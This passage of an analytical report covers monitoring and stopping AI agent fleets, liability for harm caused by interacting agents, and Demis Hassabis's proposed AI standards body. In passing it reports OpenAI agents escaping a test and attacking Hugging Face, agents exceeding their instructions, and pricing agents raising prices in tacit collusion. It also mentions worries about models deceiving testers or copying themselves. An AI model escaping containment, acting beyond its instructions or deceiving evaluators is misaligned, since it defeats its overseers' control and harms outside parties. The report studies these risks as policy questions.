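The attack on Hugging Face shows the danger of waiting, since OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded to earlier signals. OpenAI now gives staff 30 minutes after the most serious kind of alert to establish that it is a false alarm, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. It aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying, so the whole process could take about an hour. That might be soon enough for a group of agents that takes days to mount an attack, but Knight Capital lost $460 million in less time, so fleets that trade or control equipment may need automatic stops.

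How readily an operator should stop depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that stopping would prevent and C the cost of stopping unnecessarily. Stopping makes sense when

p · L > (1 − p) · C, which means p > C / (C + L).

Suppose an unnecessary stop costs the retailer $2,000 in staff time and delayed refunds, while stopping a real fault saves $200,000. The retailer should stop the fleet whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 2,000 / 202,000, or about 1%.

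Suppose a serious fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000. The retailer's monitor detects 99% of faults but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 100,000 hours, it would produce 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of alarms would be real, but that is well above 1%, so the retailer should stop its agents every time, or about once every four days.

The same monitor would not suit a fleet whose sudden absence does as much damage as a fault. The threshold would then be 50%, so an alarm that is real 9% of the time would not justify an immediate shutdown. The operator could improve the monitor so that it raises a tenth as many false alarms, which would make about half of its alarms real. But better monitoring costs money, and OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. The operator could also reduce C by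 preparing another way to provide the service.

### Agents that run essential services

When agents help run a hospital, a power grid or an emergency call centre, anyone who orders them to stop needs to know what will take over the agents' work. In the earlier power cut example, switching off the grid agent would have removed the network's protection. Limiting how fast the charging agent could add cars would instead have reduced demand and left that protection in place.

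Even a short, deliberate interruption can cause problems that outlast it. On 9 August 2019, two large generators in Britain disconnected within moments of each other. To keep the rest of the grid working, automatic systems cut off more than a million customers. Electricity returned in under an hour, but some trains had shut down automatically and could not restart until a technician arrived. Passengers waited for hours, and delays continued into the next day.

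Regulators could require operators of essential services to decide in advance which tasks must continue and who will take them over. In a hospital's scheduling fleet, agents might stop making new appointments while staff can still see existing ones. The hospital would also have to practise working without the agents, since staff who have not done a job for years may no longer be able to do it quickly.

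A developer would find such planning much harder. It can cut off a flawed model for all its customers but may not know which of them use it for essential work, such as dispatching ambulances. If operators recorded essential uses in the register described earlier, the developer could warn those operators before the shutdown or, if the danger allowed, give them time to switch to their backup.

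## Who pays when harm comes from many agents

Stopping a fleet limits the damage but does not compensate people already harmed. Contracts often settle who bears a loss. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* points out that cases without a contract are harder. Victims of an open agent population will often have no contract with the operators.

Suppose three delivery companies, A, B and C, run agents that decide when to move goods into a cold store. The store's cooling system can handle 100 pallets an hour and shuts down above that. One afternoon all three fleets react to the same storm forecast, and each sends 60 pallets within the hour. The cooling fails, and a drug wholesaler loses medicines worth $12 million. Its contract with the store excludes such losses, so it has to claim against A, B and C. None of the companies told its agents to overload the store, and every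 agent had passed its tests.

### Negligence

Negligence is the usual claim for accidental harm between strangers. A claimant has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the claimant's position.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- Cause: the breach led to the harm.
- Foreseeability: a reasonable company could have foreseen harm of that kind.

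If A's agents alone had sent 180 pallets because staff had removed a limit, the wholesaler could probably prove all four. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group of judges and lawyers, examined such claims in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the taskforce concluded that English law is generally flexible enough to deal with them. The taskforce's statement does not bind the courts.

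Each step is harder when the harm comes from many agents interacting. Courts find a duty of care more readily when carelessness injures people or damages property than when it only costs someone money. The wholesaler lost goods, so it has a reasonable case, but a shop that lost sales because other companies' agents disrupted its market might have none.

To prove breach, the wholesaler has to show what each company should have done differently. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

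cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of loss.

A limit on deliveries that would prevent a 1% yearly chance of a $12 million loss is worth up to $120,000 a year. A company that refused to spend $50,000 on it would be careless. But the law would not expect the company to spend $5 million a year testing its agents with every other fleet that might use the store.

Causation is even harder to establish. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's breach. If A had sent nothing, B and C would have sent 120 pallets and the cooling would still have failed. The same is true if B or C had sent nothing. Taken literally, the test implies that nobody caused the loss.

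One answer from legal theory is the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. A's 60 pallets and B's 60 were enough together but not alone, so A and B both count as causes, and so does C. English courts sometimes accept a "material contribution" to the harm instead. The taskforce added this approach to its final statement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*.

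A court can apply these tests only if it knows what each fleet did. Nugteren reports that human experts in the 2025 study of failed agent groups mentioned earlier needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the records, and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. Those experts had full logs, whereas the wholesaler would first have to get logs from three companies.

### Was the harm foreseeable?

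A, B and C would probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what three separate fleets would do together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) rejects this kind of defence, arguing that a company has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens.

One case they cite is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, although the explosion was not. In the same way, a company that moves goods in bulk can foresee that its agents might overload a store, even if it cannot predict which other fleets will be involved.

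Blycha and colleagues add that companies have now read about many agents that exceeded their instructions. An operator therefore cannot use its agents' unpredictability as an excuse, because unpredictability is part of the risk it accepted.

California makes a similar argument about the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says every major AI developer has identified the underlying problem. Both remarks will make it harder for any developer to claim that it could not have foreseen a similar attack.

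The California case may not settle the issue, because the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. It would also do little to compensate Hugging Face for its losses. Besides changed practices and surrendered profits, California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, IBTimes UK reports. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI's statements misled.

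The companies' best reply is that no operator can foresee how strangers' agents will behave. Nugteren accepts that companies cannot test their systems against every possible partner. Defining the harm too broadly, as "financial loss" for example, is also a risk, because every business can foresee that and the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing. Courts do limit which harms count as foreseeable. In *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008), which Blycha and colleagues also cite, a man developed a serious psychiatric illness after seeing a dead fly in an unopened bottle of water. Canada's Supreme Court rejected his claim because a person of ordinary resilience would not have reacted so severely.

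The defence is weaker for familiar dangers, such as overloaded facilities or leaked passwords, than for new kinds of harm. An operator can limit what its own agents do without knowing whose agents they will meet. In either case, foreseeability is only one of the four requirements, and an operator that loses on it may still win on breach or causation.

### Product liability

A claimant can avoid arguing about carelessness by suing over a defective product. The claimant must then prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

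The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends this kind of claim to AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

| Issue | Rule | Effect on claims about agents |
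|---|---|---|
| Product | Software counts (Article 4) | A claimant can sue over an agent or the model inside it |
| Claimant | People, not companies (Article 5) | The wholesaler cannot claim |
| Damage | Death, injury, loss of property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data not used for work at all (Article 6) | Lost profits alone do not count |
| Defendant | Manufacturers, component makers, importers and some others (Article 8) | An operator is liable mainly if it built, imported or substantially modified the agent |
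| Evidence | Courts can order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect or its effect (Articles 9 and 10) | Technical complexity is less of an obstacle |
| Several companies | Each can owe the victim the full amount (Article 12) | One company's insolvency need not reduce the payment |

Software counts as a product even if customers use it as a cloud service, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The directive excludes free, open-source software that people develop outside a business, so someone harmed by a hobbyist's agent may have no manufacturer to sue.

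#### Products that work as designed

In the power cut example, a patient died after three agents, each from a different provider, had followed their instructions. The patient's family could claim under the directive but would have to show that at least one agent was defective.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under Article 7, courts must consider how other products might foreseeably affect it, if people can be expected to use them together. This fits cases where a connected product makes an agent malfunction, but fits less well when an agent works normally and harms people through its effect on a stranger's system. A court might also doubt that agents are "used together" just because they share an electricity network.

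The family could still argue that people are entitled to expect software not to start charging 100,000 cars at once. If the court agreed, Article 13 would prevent the charging agent's manufacturer from reducing the compensation by blaming the trading agent. The manufacturer could try to recover part of the money from other liable companies afterwards.

A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. It might cite Google DeepMind's statement that researchers lack tools to predict how large groups of agents behave. This defence will weaken as research improves, because the test includes the time when the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates.

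#### National laws and the withdrawn directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By June only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland still had no published draft five days before the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may be left with the old rules for a time.

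A different proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped the wholesaler. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts order companies to provide evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Companies as well as individuals could have used it.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). The wholesaler therefore depends on national negligence law. Even the proposed directive would not have helped the wholesaler if none of the three companies had been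 careless.

#### Britain and the United States

Britain may follow the EU. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its *Product liability* consultation also suggests presuming a defect, and sharing the risk in some way, when evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain. Any new law would come after the commission's final report, which it expects to publish in late 2027.

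American courts have not settled whether an AI service is a product. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, includes two claims for product liability and two for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would also matter for agents.

In US law, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a dangerous product that another company builds with it. Srinivasan points out that this rule assumes somebody chose the components. But when one company's agent selects two other agents while working, no person has designed the combination. A court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never chose.

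### A principal's responsibility for its agent

Employers have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful. This rule, called vicarious liability or *respondeat superior*, would suit agent fleets if it applied to software, because victims could recover damages from the operator without proving that it had failed to supervise its agents.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which its operator would be responsible. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce therefore concluded that vicarious liability does not cover an AI's own acts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. An employer could still be liable if an employee used an agent carelessly.

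Courts can sometimes hold the operator liable more directly, by treating the software's actions as the operator's own. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own incorrect statements. That year, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. These cases suggest that neither the operator nor the software company can safely blame the software.

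Liability is harder to assign when agents recruit other agents. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. It is difficult to hold the user responsible under US copyright law, because the user gave a lawful instruction and did not know about the copying. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses.

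If the extra agents belong to other companies, the link is weaker still. A business is generally responsible for its employees but not for an independent contractor, and another company's agent resembles a contractor. Some duties are "non-delegable", meaning a company remains responsible for them whoever does the work. A hospital may owe such a duty to its patients, but A, B and C probably owed no such duty to the wholesaler.

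Since January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove their case, and the law does not divide the loss among companies whose agents acted together.

### Can companies collude without an agreement?

Competition law usually holds no one liable when sellers' separate decisions raise prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. A seller breaks neither rule by merely watching its competitors' prices and adjusting its own, even if every seller does this and customers pay more.

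Pricing agents could therefore produce the effect of a cartel without the conduct that makes a cartel unlawful. In the experiments described earlier, agents raised prices without exchanging messages. If their operators neither planned this nor communicated with each other, customers would struggle to show that the operators had broken the law.

Companies can break competition law without meeting in person. In the *Eturas* case (2016), a Lithuanian booking system messaged travel agencies about a limit on discounts and then applied the limit automatically. The EU's top court ruled that agencies that knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have colluded. Competitors that knowingly rely on the same pricing agent might face a similar argument, especially if they give it confidential data.

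The law is less clear if agents settle on a price in messages that no person reads. A court could treat the messages as the companies' own words, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. But the companies could argue that they did not knowingly coordinate with anyone.

In the United States, customers who prove price fixing can recover three times their loss. An overcharge of $12 million would cost the sellers $36 million if they had agreed on prices, and nothing under the Sherman Act if their agents had merely learned to match each other's prices. Lawmakers could close this gap by banning particular pricing methods, but a ban on reacting to competitors' prices would also stop sellers from cutting prices to compete.

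### A claimed proof that fair accountability is impossible

The difficulties so far concern particular legal rules. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a broader claim. They argue that once AI agents become autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility fairly among the individuals involved, however good the oversight. They set four conditions for a fair division:

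- Attributability: only those who helped cause the outcome bear responsibility.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could predict the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share is more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to groups in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. It measures each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the share of its actions that a human supervisor would not have approved, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If Λ is the lowest result among the agents and n is the number of participants in the smallest loop, all four conditions cannot hold when

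Λ > 1 − 1/n.

Take a loop of one supervisor and two agents, so that the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If both agents score 0.9 on each measure, Λ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is above it. The proof then works as follows:

1. Some outcomes arise only from the loop, so only its three participants can bear responsibility for them.
2. Because the agents are so independent, no participant can predict such an outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.
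3. Each participant can therefore bear at most 19% of the responsibility, and all three together at most 57%.
4. The remaining 43% belongs to nobody, which breaks the completeness condition.

For a $12 million loss, that would leave about $5.2 million unassigned.

Courts do not use foreseeability to limit each person's share of the damages. A driver who runs a red light may have had only a 1% chance of hitting someone, but has to pay for the whole injury if it happens. Product liability and vicarious liability can make a company pay even when it was not at fault. The law can also hold several companies jointly liable for one loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability as a precedent for the shared accountability they think highly autonomous agents will require.

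The model also leaves out some important groups. It assumes that feedback within a loop settles down, which excludes spirals like the flash crash. The threshold also rises with the size of the smallest loop, to 0.9 for ten participants, because more participants share the responsibility. But in practice, a loss with ten possible defendants is usually harder to allocate than one with fewer.

One step of the published proof also seems doubtful. According to that step, a participant who knows little about the other agents' decisions cannot assign a high probability to the outcome. But some outcomes are likely whatever the agents decide, so a participant can foresee them without knowing those decisions. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their predictions on 3,000 simulated groups, but simulations cannot show whether the four conditions match real law.

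If the theorem is correct within its assumptions, tying each person's liability to their own foresight would leave some victims without full compensation. That supports joint or strict liability, but it does not show that accountability is impossible.

### Dividing the $12 million

Suppose the wholesaler overcomes these difficulties, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to A, 30% to B and 20% to C. B is insolvent and pays nothing.

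| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Wholesaler receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its share | $6 million | $0 of $3.6 million | $2.4 million | $8.4 million |
| Joint liability | About $8.57 million | $0 | About $3.43 million | $12 million |
| The wholesaler cannot prove any fault | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under joint liability, A and C absorb B's share in proportion to their own fault, so A bears 50/70 of the loss and C bears 20/70. The wholesaler could collect the full amount from either company, which would then have to recover the other's part. If A also failed, C would owe all $12 million, though it was only 20% at fault.

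The choice between these rules is about who should bear the risk of insolvency. Joint liability protects the wholesaler, which did nothing wrong. It also gives A and C a reason to avoid companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. This incentive works in a marketplace where operators know each other, but not in an open population where A may not know that B's agents are present.

Neither rule helps if the wholesaler cannot prove fault. The next table compares five reforms in both situations, assuming that strict liability is joint, the companies carry enough insurance and the fund has enough money.

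| Reform | Wholesaler receives if it proves fault | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators | $12 million | $12 million |
| Liability by share of activity | $8 million | $8 million |
| Compulsory insurance, with each company liable only for its share | $12 million | $0 |
| Compensation fund | $12 million | $12 million |
| Legal status for agents, with $500,000 in each fleet's account | $1.5 million | $0 |

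#### Strict liability for operators

Under strict liability, an operator pays for harm its agents cause, however careful it was. A court would then have no fault to compare, so it might divide the $12 million equally between A and C.

This gives operators a reason to consider how many agents they run, as well as how carefully they run them. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that, under negligence, a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it has too little reason to limit a dangerous activity.

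In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Under its proposed limits of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, the wholesaler would have recovered less than a tenth of its loss. When agents from different companies act together, Srinivasan suggests several ways to allocate liability, including a presumption that the developer of the agent that coordinated the others is primarily responsible. This would give victims an obvious company to sue, but A, B and C's fleets had no coordinator.

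The best objection is that operators may lack practical ways to control the risk and insure against it. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could then discourage companies from using agents at all. They propose registering every agent to a legally responsible person. That would help victims find the operator, but A still would not know how many pallets B and C were about to send.

Strict liability also does not remove the need to prove cause. The wholesaler would still have to show that the three fleets had overloaded the store.

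#### Liability by share of activity

A court could instead divide the loss according to how much each company's agents did. *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is a precedent. Many companies had sold the same harmful drug, and the claimant could not show which one had made the pills her mother took. California's Supreme Court allowed her to recover damages from manufacturers according to their market shares.

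Each fleet sent 60 of the 180 pallets, so A, B and C would owe $4 million each. The wholesaler would not have to prove fault, but it could not collect B's $4 million. California's courts later confirmed that each manufacturer under the *Sindell* rule pays only its own share, so the victim bears the loss if one of them is insolvent.

This approach encourages operators to reduce their agents' activity but does little to make that activity safer. A careful company that sends 60 pallets pays as much as a reckless one that sends 60. What each company owes also depends heavily on what the court counts. If C's agents had made 80% of the requests to the store's booking system, and the court counted requests instead of pallets, C would owe $9.6 million. Operators would then redesign their agents to make fewer, larger requests, which could be more dangerous.

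Activity shares therefore make most sense when the companies do much the same thing and nobody can tell whose conduct was worse. They would work badly for the power cut, where the three agents did entirely different things.

#### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to carry insurance so that victims are compensated even when the driver at fault has no money. If A, B and C had to insure their agents, B's insurer would pay its $3.6 million and the wholesaler would receive the full amount. But liability insurance pays only when the insured company is liable. If the wholesaler could not prove negligence, it would receive nothing, so compulsory insurance works best alongside strict liability. The European Parliament combined the two in its 2020 proposal.

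Insurers can also encourage safety by charging more for fleets without spending limits or reliable shutdown systems. But insured companies may take less care because someone else pays, so insurers usually make them pay the first part of each loss.

Correlated failures are a more serious problem. Insurance works well when only a few customers claim in a given year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year, or $10,000 per operator, whether or not the failures are correlated.

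| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | About $20 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | About $10 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital, at 5% | $0.5 million | $49.5 million |
| Premium per operator, before other costs | About $10,500 | About $59,500 |

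Insurers can price correlated losses if they know how strong the correlation is, but the price may be several times higher than for independent losses. They now have little history from which to estimate the correlation, and past claims may be of little use in predicting losses from the next version of a model. Insurers could reduce the risk by covering fleets that run on different models, but this would not protect them from a flaw that those models share.

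Some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If the law required operators to buy cover that few insurers would sell, only the largest companies might be able to run agents.

Governments have dealt with similar problems before. After the 11 September 2001 attacks made insurers reluctant to cover terrorism, the United States agreed to share the largest losses. Under US nuclear law, each reactor's operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. This provides about $16 billion without anyone having to estimate the exact chance of a disaster, and it gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. But the nuclear system involves fewer than a hundred reactors, all known to the regulator,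 while nobody has a complete list of companies that run agents.

#### A compensation fund

A fund could pay the wholesaler without waiting for a court to decide whether anyone was at fault. A levy of $12,000 on each of 1,000 operators would cover one loss of this size a year. The fund could then try to recover the money from A and C.

Some funds already work this way. Companies that receive oil by sea contribute to international funds for victims of tanker spills, and British motor insurers pay for accidents involving uninsured or unidentified drivers. The new EU Product Liability Directive lets member states use such schemes when no liable company can pay, preferably without funding them from taxes. These schemes would compensate only people, so lawmakers would have to extend them to cover companies like the wholesaler.

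A fund suits an open agent population especially well because victims do not need to identify the responsible operator. Its main weakness is that a flat levy makes careful companies pay for the harm careless ones cause. Charging riskier fleets more would help, but to do so the fund would need the same information as an insurer. Unregistered operators would contribute nothing, and a single correlated failure could use up many years of levies.

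A government could begin with a fund that pays only when the responsible company is insolvent or impossible to identify. In the example, the fund would pay $3.6 million to cover B's share, while A and C would remain responsible for theirs. It would cost less than a fund that covered every loss, and it would leave companies with more incentive to take care.

#### Legal status for agents

The last proposal is to let an AI agent own money and be a defendant in court, much as a company can. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. By 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. A Law Commission discussion paper has since raised the possibility of granting it to some AI systems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Idaho and Utah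 have passed laws against legal personality for AI.

Supporters of legal personhood for AI can point to a Roman arrangement described by Mukherjee and Chang, who themselves oppose personhood. Masters could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with. If a deal the master had not ordered went wrong, creditors could generally recover from the master only up to the fund's value. A similar rule would give people who deal with an agent something to claim against, even if its operator had disappeared.

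Making agents legal persons could also protect operators from the consequences of their decisions. If companies A, B and C had each placed $500,000 in their fleets' accounts, and the agents alone were liable, the wholesaler would receive at most $1.5 million. The companies would keep the profits while most of the risk fell on others. An agent loses nothing it values when a court takes its money, so the threat of a lawsuit would affect its behaviour only through the people who train and run it. Lawmakers could require a larger account or an insurance policy for each agent, but they could impose the same requirement on the operator without making the agent a legal person.

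## What Demis Hassabis has proposed

Demis Hassabis wants a new US organisation to test the most capable AI models before companies release them, and to coordinate a slowdown if the danger becomes serious. Courts and insurers, by contrast, deal mainly with harm that has already happened. Hassabis co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, led it until August 2026 (from 2014 as part of Google), and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Several rival developers have welcomed his plan, but it covers models rather than agents, and a harmful group of agents could run on models it exempts.

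### His statements from 2023 to 2026

Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in October 2023 that governments should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. According to Vísir, an Icelandic news site, he suggested starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would later oversee AI development. He also worried that an AI system might copy itself without permission, which would make it harder to switch off.

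In 2024, while still chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis said on the company's podcast that agent-based systems might eventually pose the highest risks. He was arguing that regulation must be easy to change, because rules written five years earlier would have dealt with a very different kind of AI. For the time being, he preferred to update existing rules in fields such as health and transport, and to test the most advanced models. He most wanted to test for deception, because a model that can deceive its testers makes their other results unreliable.

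At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis said that AI rules work only if most countries agree to them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). The United States and Britain had refused to sign a joint statement there. In March he warned that small errors by an AI system can ruin a long plan.

In May 2026, Hassabis, again speaking as chief executive, described the coming year of AI agents as "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029. He was commenting on how well society is preparing and did not propose any rules for agents.

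At Stanford University that month, Hassabis said developers were in a prisoners' dilemma, because a company that takes longer to make a model safe falls behind one that does not. In the transcript from McDowell (2026), he calls for some form of government involvement and for rules that can adapt quickly, with advice from the leading developers. He would have preferred to build AGI in a research institute like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that took ten years longer.

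Hassabis published his detailed proposal on 14 July 2026 in an essay he signed as chief executive. The attack on Hugging Face had ended the day before, and the company did not disclose it for another two days.

On 5 August Hassabis announced he was becoming chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He handed over daily operations to focus on long-term strategy and scientific research, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

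As chair, he told a summit in Dublin in October that recent hacking by AI agents was an "early warning" of what more powerful systems could do within a couple of years. The Indian Express reports that he thought the world would eventually need an international standards body, whose certification process would be proportionate to the risks and able to change quickly. Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* reports that he also called for secure sandboxes and said AI companies should learn about containment from experts in biology and nuclear safety. Better containment would have addressed the immediate problem in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

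On 4 December Hassabis backed the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched with several AI companies. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). This gives operators a role, which Hassabis's July proposal largely does not, but the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis valued them for looking beyond regulation to questions about human values.

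Hassabis has changed his preferred institution more than his reasons for wanting one. In 2023 he favoured intergovernmental bodies. By July 2026 he wanted the United States to go first, with an industry-funded organisation, and hoped other countries would follow.

### The warning about compounding errors

Hassabis gave his March 2025 warning at a Google Cloud event while discussing world models, which predict how an AI system's surroundings will respond to its actions. He said that if such a model has a 1% error rate, the errors compound over a plan of 50 to 100 steps until the outcome is potentially "50/50", according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says AI isn't a 'silver bullet'*.

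If each step independently has an error rate of e, and one error ruins the plan, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Steps in the plan | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 69 | 50% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | Practically 0% | 0.7% |

Hassabis's "50/50" is therefore about right for a 69-step plan. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*, apparently covering the same event, puts the number of steps at 5,000. With a 1% error rate per step, a plan that long would almost certainly fail.

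The right-hand column shows how much correcting mistakes helps. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and a 100-step plan succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%.

This calculation concerns one agent's plan rather than a fleet. It could also describe a job that several agents carry out in sequence, because the chance of success depends on the number of steps, not on who performs them. But it does not cover agents whose separate tasks affect one another. In the earlier power cut example, the district lost its electricity even though all three agents carried out their instructions correctly.

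### Remarks on agents dealing with other agents

Hassabis appears to have made few public statements about how agents should deal with one another. The most direct come from the same 2025 event. He recalled DeepMind's research on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a "league" of agents could compete or cooperate. He expected multi-agent systems to become useful within a couple of years, and said a general agent such as Google's Gemini could call on specialised ones for mathematics or programming.

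Computer Weekly reports that Hassabis called the question of how agents should cooperate or compete "a very interesting branch of research". His example resembles a fleet, since one company's general agent directs the specialists. He did not say who should oversee agents belonging to different companies, or who should act if their dealings caused harm.

Google DeepMind's researchers have published much more on this subject, including the patchwork hypothesis, and the company helps fund research into it. Their papers set out their own views and are not evidence of Hassabis's.

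### How FINRA works

Hassabis wants the new organisation to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds and the government oversees.

A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA. FINRA writes rules for its members, sets examinations for their staff, inspects firms and looks for suspicious trading. It can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Member firms fund FINRA through fees, but its board has more people from outside the industry than from within it.

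This arrangement gives the regulator money and expertise without using taxes. It also depends heavily on public law. Congress gave the SEC authority over such organisations and made membership compulsory for most firms. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably cannot exercise that much government power alone. An AI organisation that could keep a model off the market might need a similar review, which would take time.

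### The proposed Standards Body

The new Standards Body would work in roughly the following way, according to Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and sets thresholds on them. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The body encourages these developers to follow good practice, for example by publishing technical details, protecting their systems, vetting key staff and paying for enough safety research.
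3. A developer voluntarily shares a new frontier model up to 30 days before release.
4. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", the system becomes mandatory. A frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whichever country it came from and whether it was open or closed.
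6. After release, developers work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

The tests would change often, perhaps every three months at first. Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train a model to do well on them.

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview, Hassabis went further and said independent members should be in the majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be substantial enough to attract leading researchers and buy the computing power for large tests.

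The proposed review would last "up to 30 days", which is a maximum. Some reports have misstated this as at least 30 days, which would be a stricter requirement.

#### From voluntary to mandatory

Hassabis's account of the prisoners' dilemma shows why a voluntary system might not last. Suppose two developers each decide whether to take time over safety or release a model quickly. The numbers are invented and represent how well each developer does.

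| | B takes time | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
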